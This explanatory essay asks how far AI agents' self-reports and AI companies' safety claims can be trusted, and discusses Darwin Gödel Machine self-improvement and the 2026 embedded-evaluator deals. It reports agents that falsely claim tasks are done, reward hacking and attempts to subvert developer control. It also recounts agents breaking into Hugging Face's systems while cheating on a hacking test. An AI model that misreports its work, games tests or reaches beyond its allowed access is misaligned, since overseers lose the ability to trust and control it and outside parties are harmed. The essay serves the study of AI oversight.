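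If nobody had checked, the company would see only 840 reports of "done" and 160 of "not done", though it might know from elsewhere that about 80 per cent of such tasks get finished. An agent that reported "done" for 84 per cent of finished tasks and 84 per cent of unfinished ones would produce the same totals, and its reports would be worthless. The company couldn't tell from the reports which kind of agent it had. A manager could still guess the rates from experience with similar agents, but her confidence would then come from that experience and be only as good as the guess.

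Measured rates apply only to the kinds of tasks that people checked and to the version of the agent that did them. They can also mislead if the agent can tell which tasks people will check.

### The case for asking anyway

Self-reports take almost no effort to produce, and people can verify many of them later. A proof of Con(T) in T leaves a doubtful reader with nothing further to inspect, but if an agent reports deleting a file, anyone with access to the disk can test the report. People can also learn a good deal about the reports they don't check by testing a small random sample. In the example, 80 of the 840 reports of "done" are false. If the company checks 50 of them at random, the chance of finding no false report is below 1 per cent.

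Admissions of fault can be more informative than claims of success, just as finding that a set of beliefs undermines itself is more informative than finding that it supports itself. In the table, the agent reports "not done" for 60 per cent of unfinished tasks and 5 per cent of finished ones, so an admission has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of failure. It raises the probability that the task is unfinished from 0.20 to 0.75. Admissions are informative only if the agent rarely reports faults that don't exist. If an agent reported problems with half of its tasks, whatever their state, its reports would give no information.

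Self-reports are least useful for claims that people cannot check. If a model states that it would never work against its developers, people have no file to inspect and no past cases with known answers to compare. Researchers could build models with known faults and count how many admit them, but they would have to assume that accidental faults behave in the same way. Self-reports are most useful when people can check some cases themselves but don't have time to check the rest.

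### Tests in place of proofs

Developers can also disregard what an agent reports and measure what it does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took this approach to self-improvement. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, as the original Gödel machine required. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats a cycle:

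1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a change to itself and writes the new code.
3. The system runs the new agent on a set of programming tasks to get its score.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents change only the code around the underlying language model, such as the tools for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

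The score comes from running the agent, so an agent that only reported passing its tests would not score higher. The agents also cannot change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. But choosing the best of many agents by a short test favours lucky ones. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Part of that gap is probably luck, though most of the improvement held on the full benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, so it had learned more than how to pass one test.

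A rising score on programming tasks is evidence of safety only if unsafe agents tend to score lower. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's faults worse. They ran the agents in isolated environments, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. Their design also assumes that agents that are better at programming are better at improving themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to the ability the designers want, but it still doesn't measure safety.

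### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company's account of its own models' safety is also a self-report, and in September 2026 several AI companies promised to let outsiders check theirs. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI agreed within days, and its head, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Executives of six companies then signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. These steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

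The value of an outside report depends on who controls its publication. Suppose an evaluator reports favourably on 90 per cent of companies with sound safeguards and 30 per cent of companies without them. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a company could quietly hire four such evaluators and publish only the best report, a company with poor safeguards would have a favourable report to publish about 76 per cent of the time, assuming the evaluators err independently. The ratio would fall to about 1.3, or to 1 if the company could rewrite the conclusions.

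Control over publication was in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow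 redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, earlier in the year, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the participating companies approved.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate models through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group.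 A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Naming them in advance helps readers notice if a promised report never appears.

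Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce will examine how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend). This is close to measuring how often a self-check misses problems. The more of these behaviours Transluce finds that the tests catch, the stronger the evidence a clean result will provide.

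Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI could detect it if they tried. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This preserves much of the report's value, because readers can take a refusal into account only if they know about it.

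Critics think the access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its objection. If a company chooses which staff assessors speak to, they are less likely to hear about a fault, so a report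 that finds none is weaker evidence. The restrictions don't weaken a report that does find a fault, because they work in the company's favour.

Even an assessor with full access may have to rely on AI systems' reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Future investigators could have people recheck a random sample of such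 output, including records in which the agents found nothing, and publish the error rates with their conclusions.
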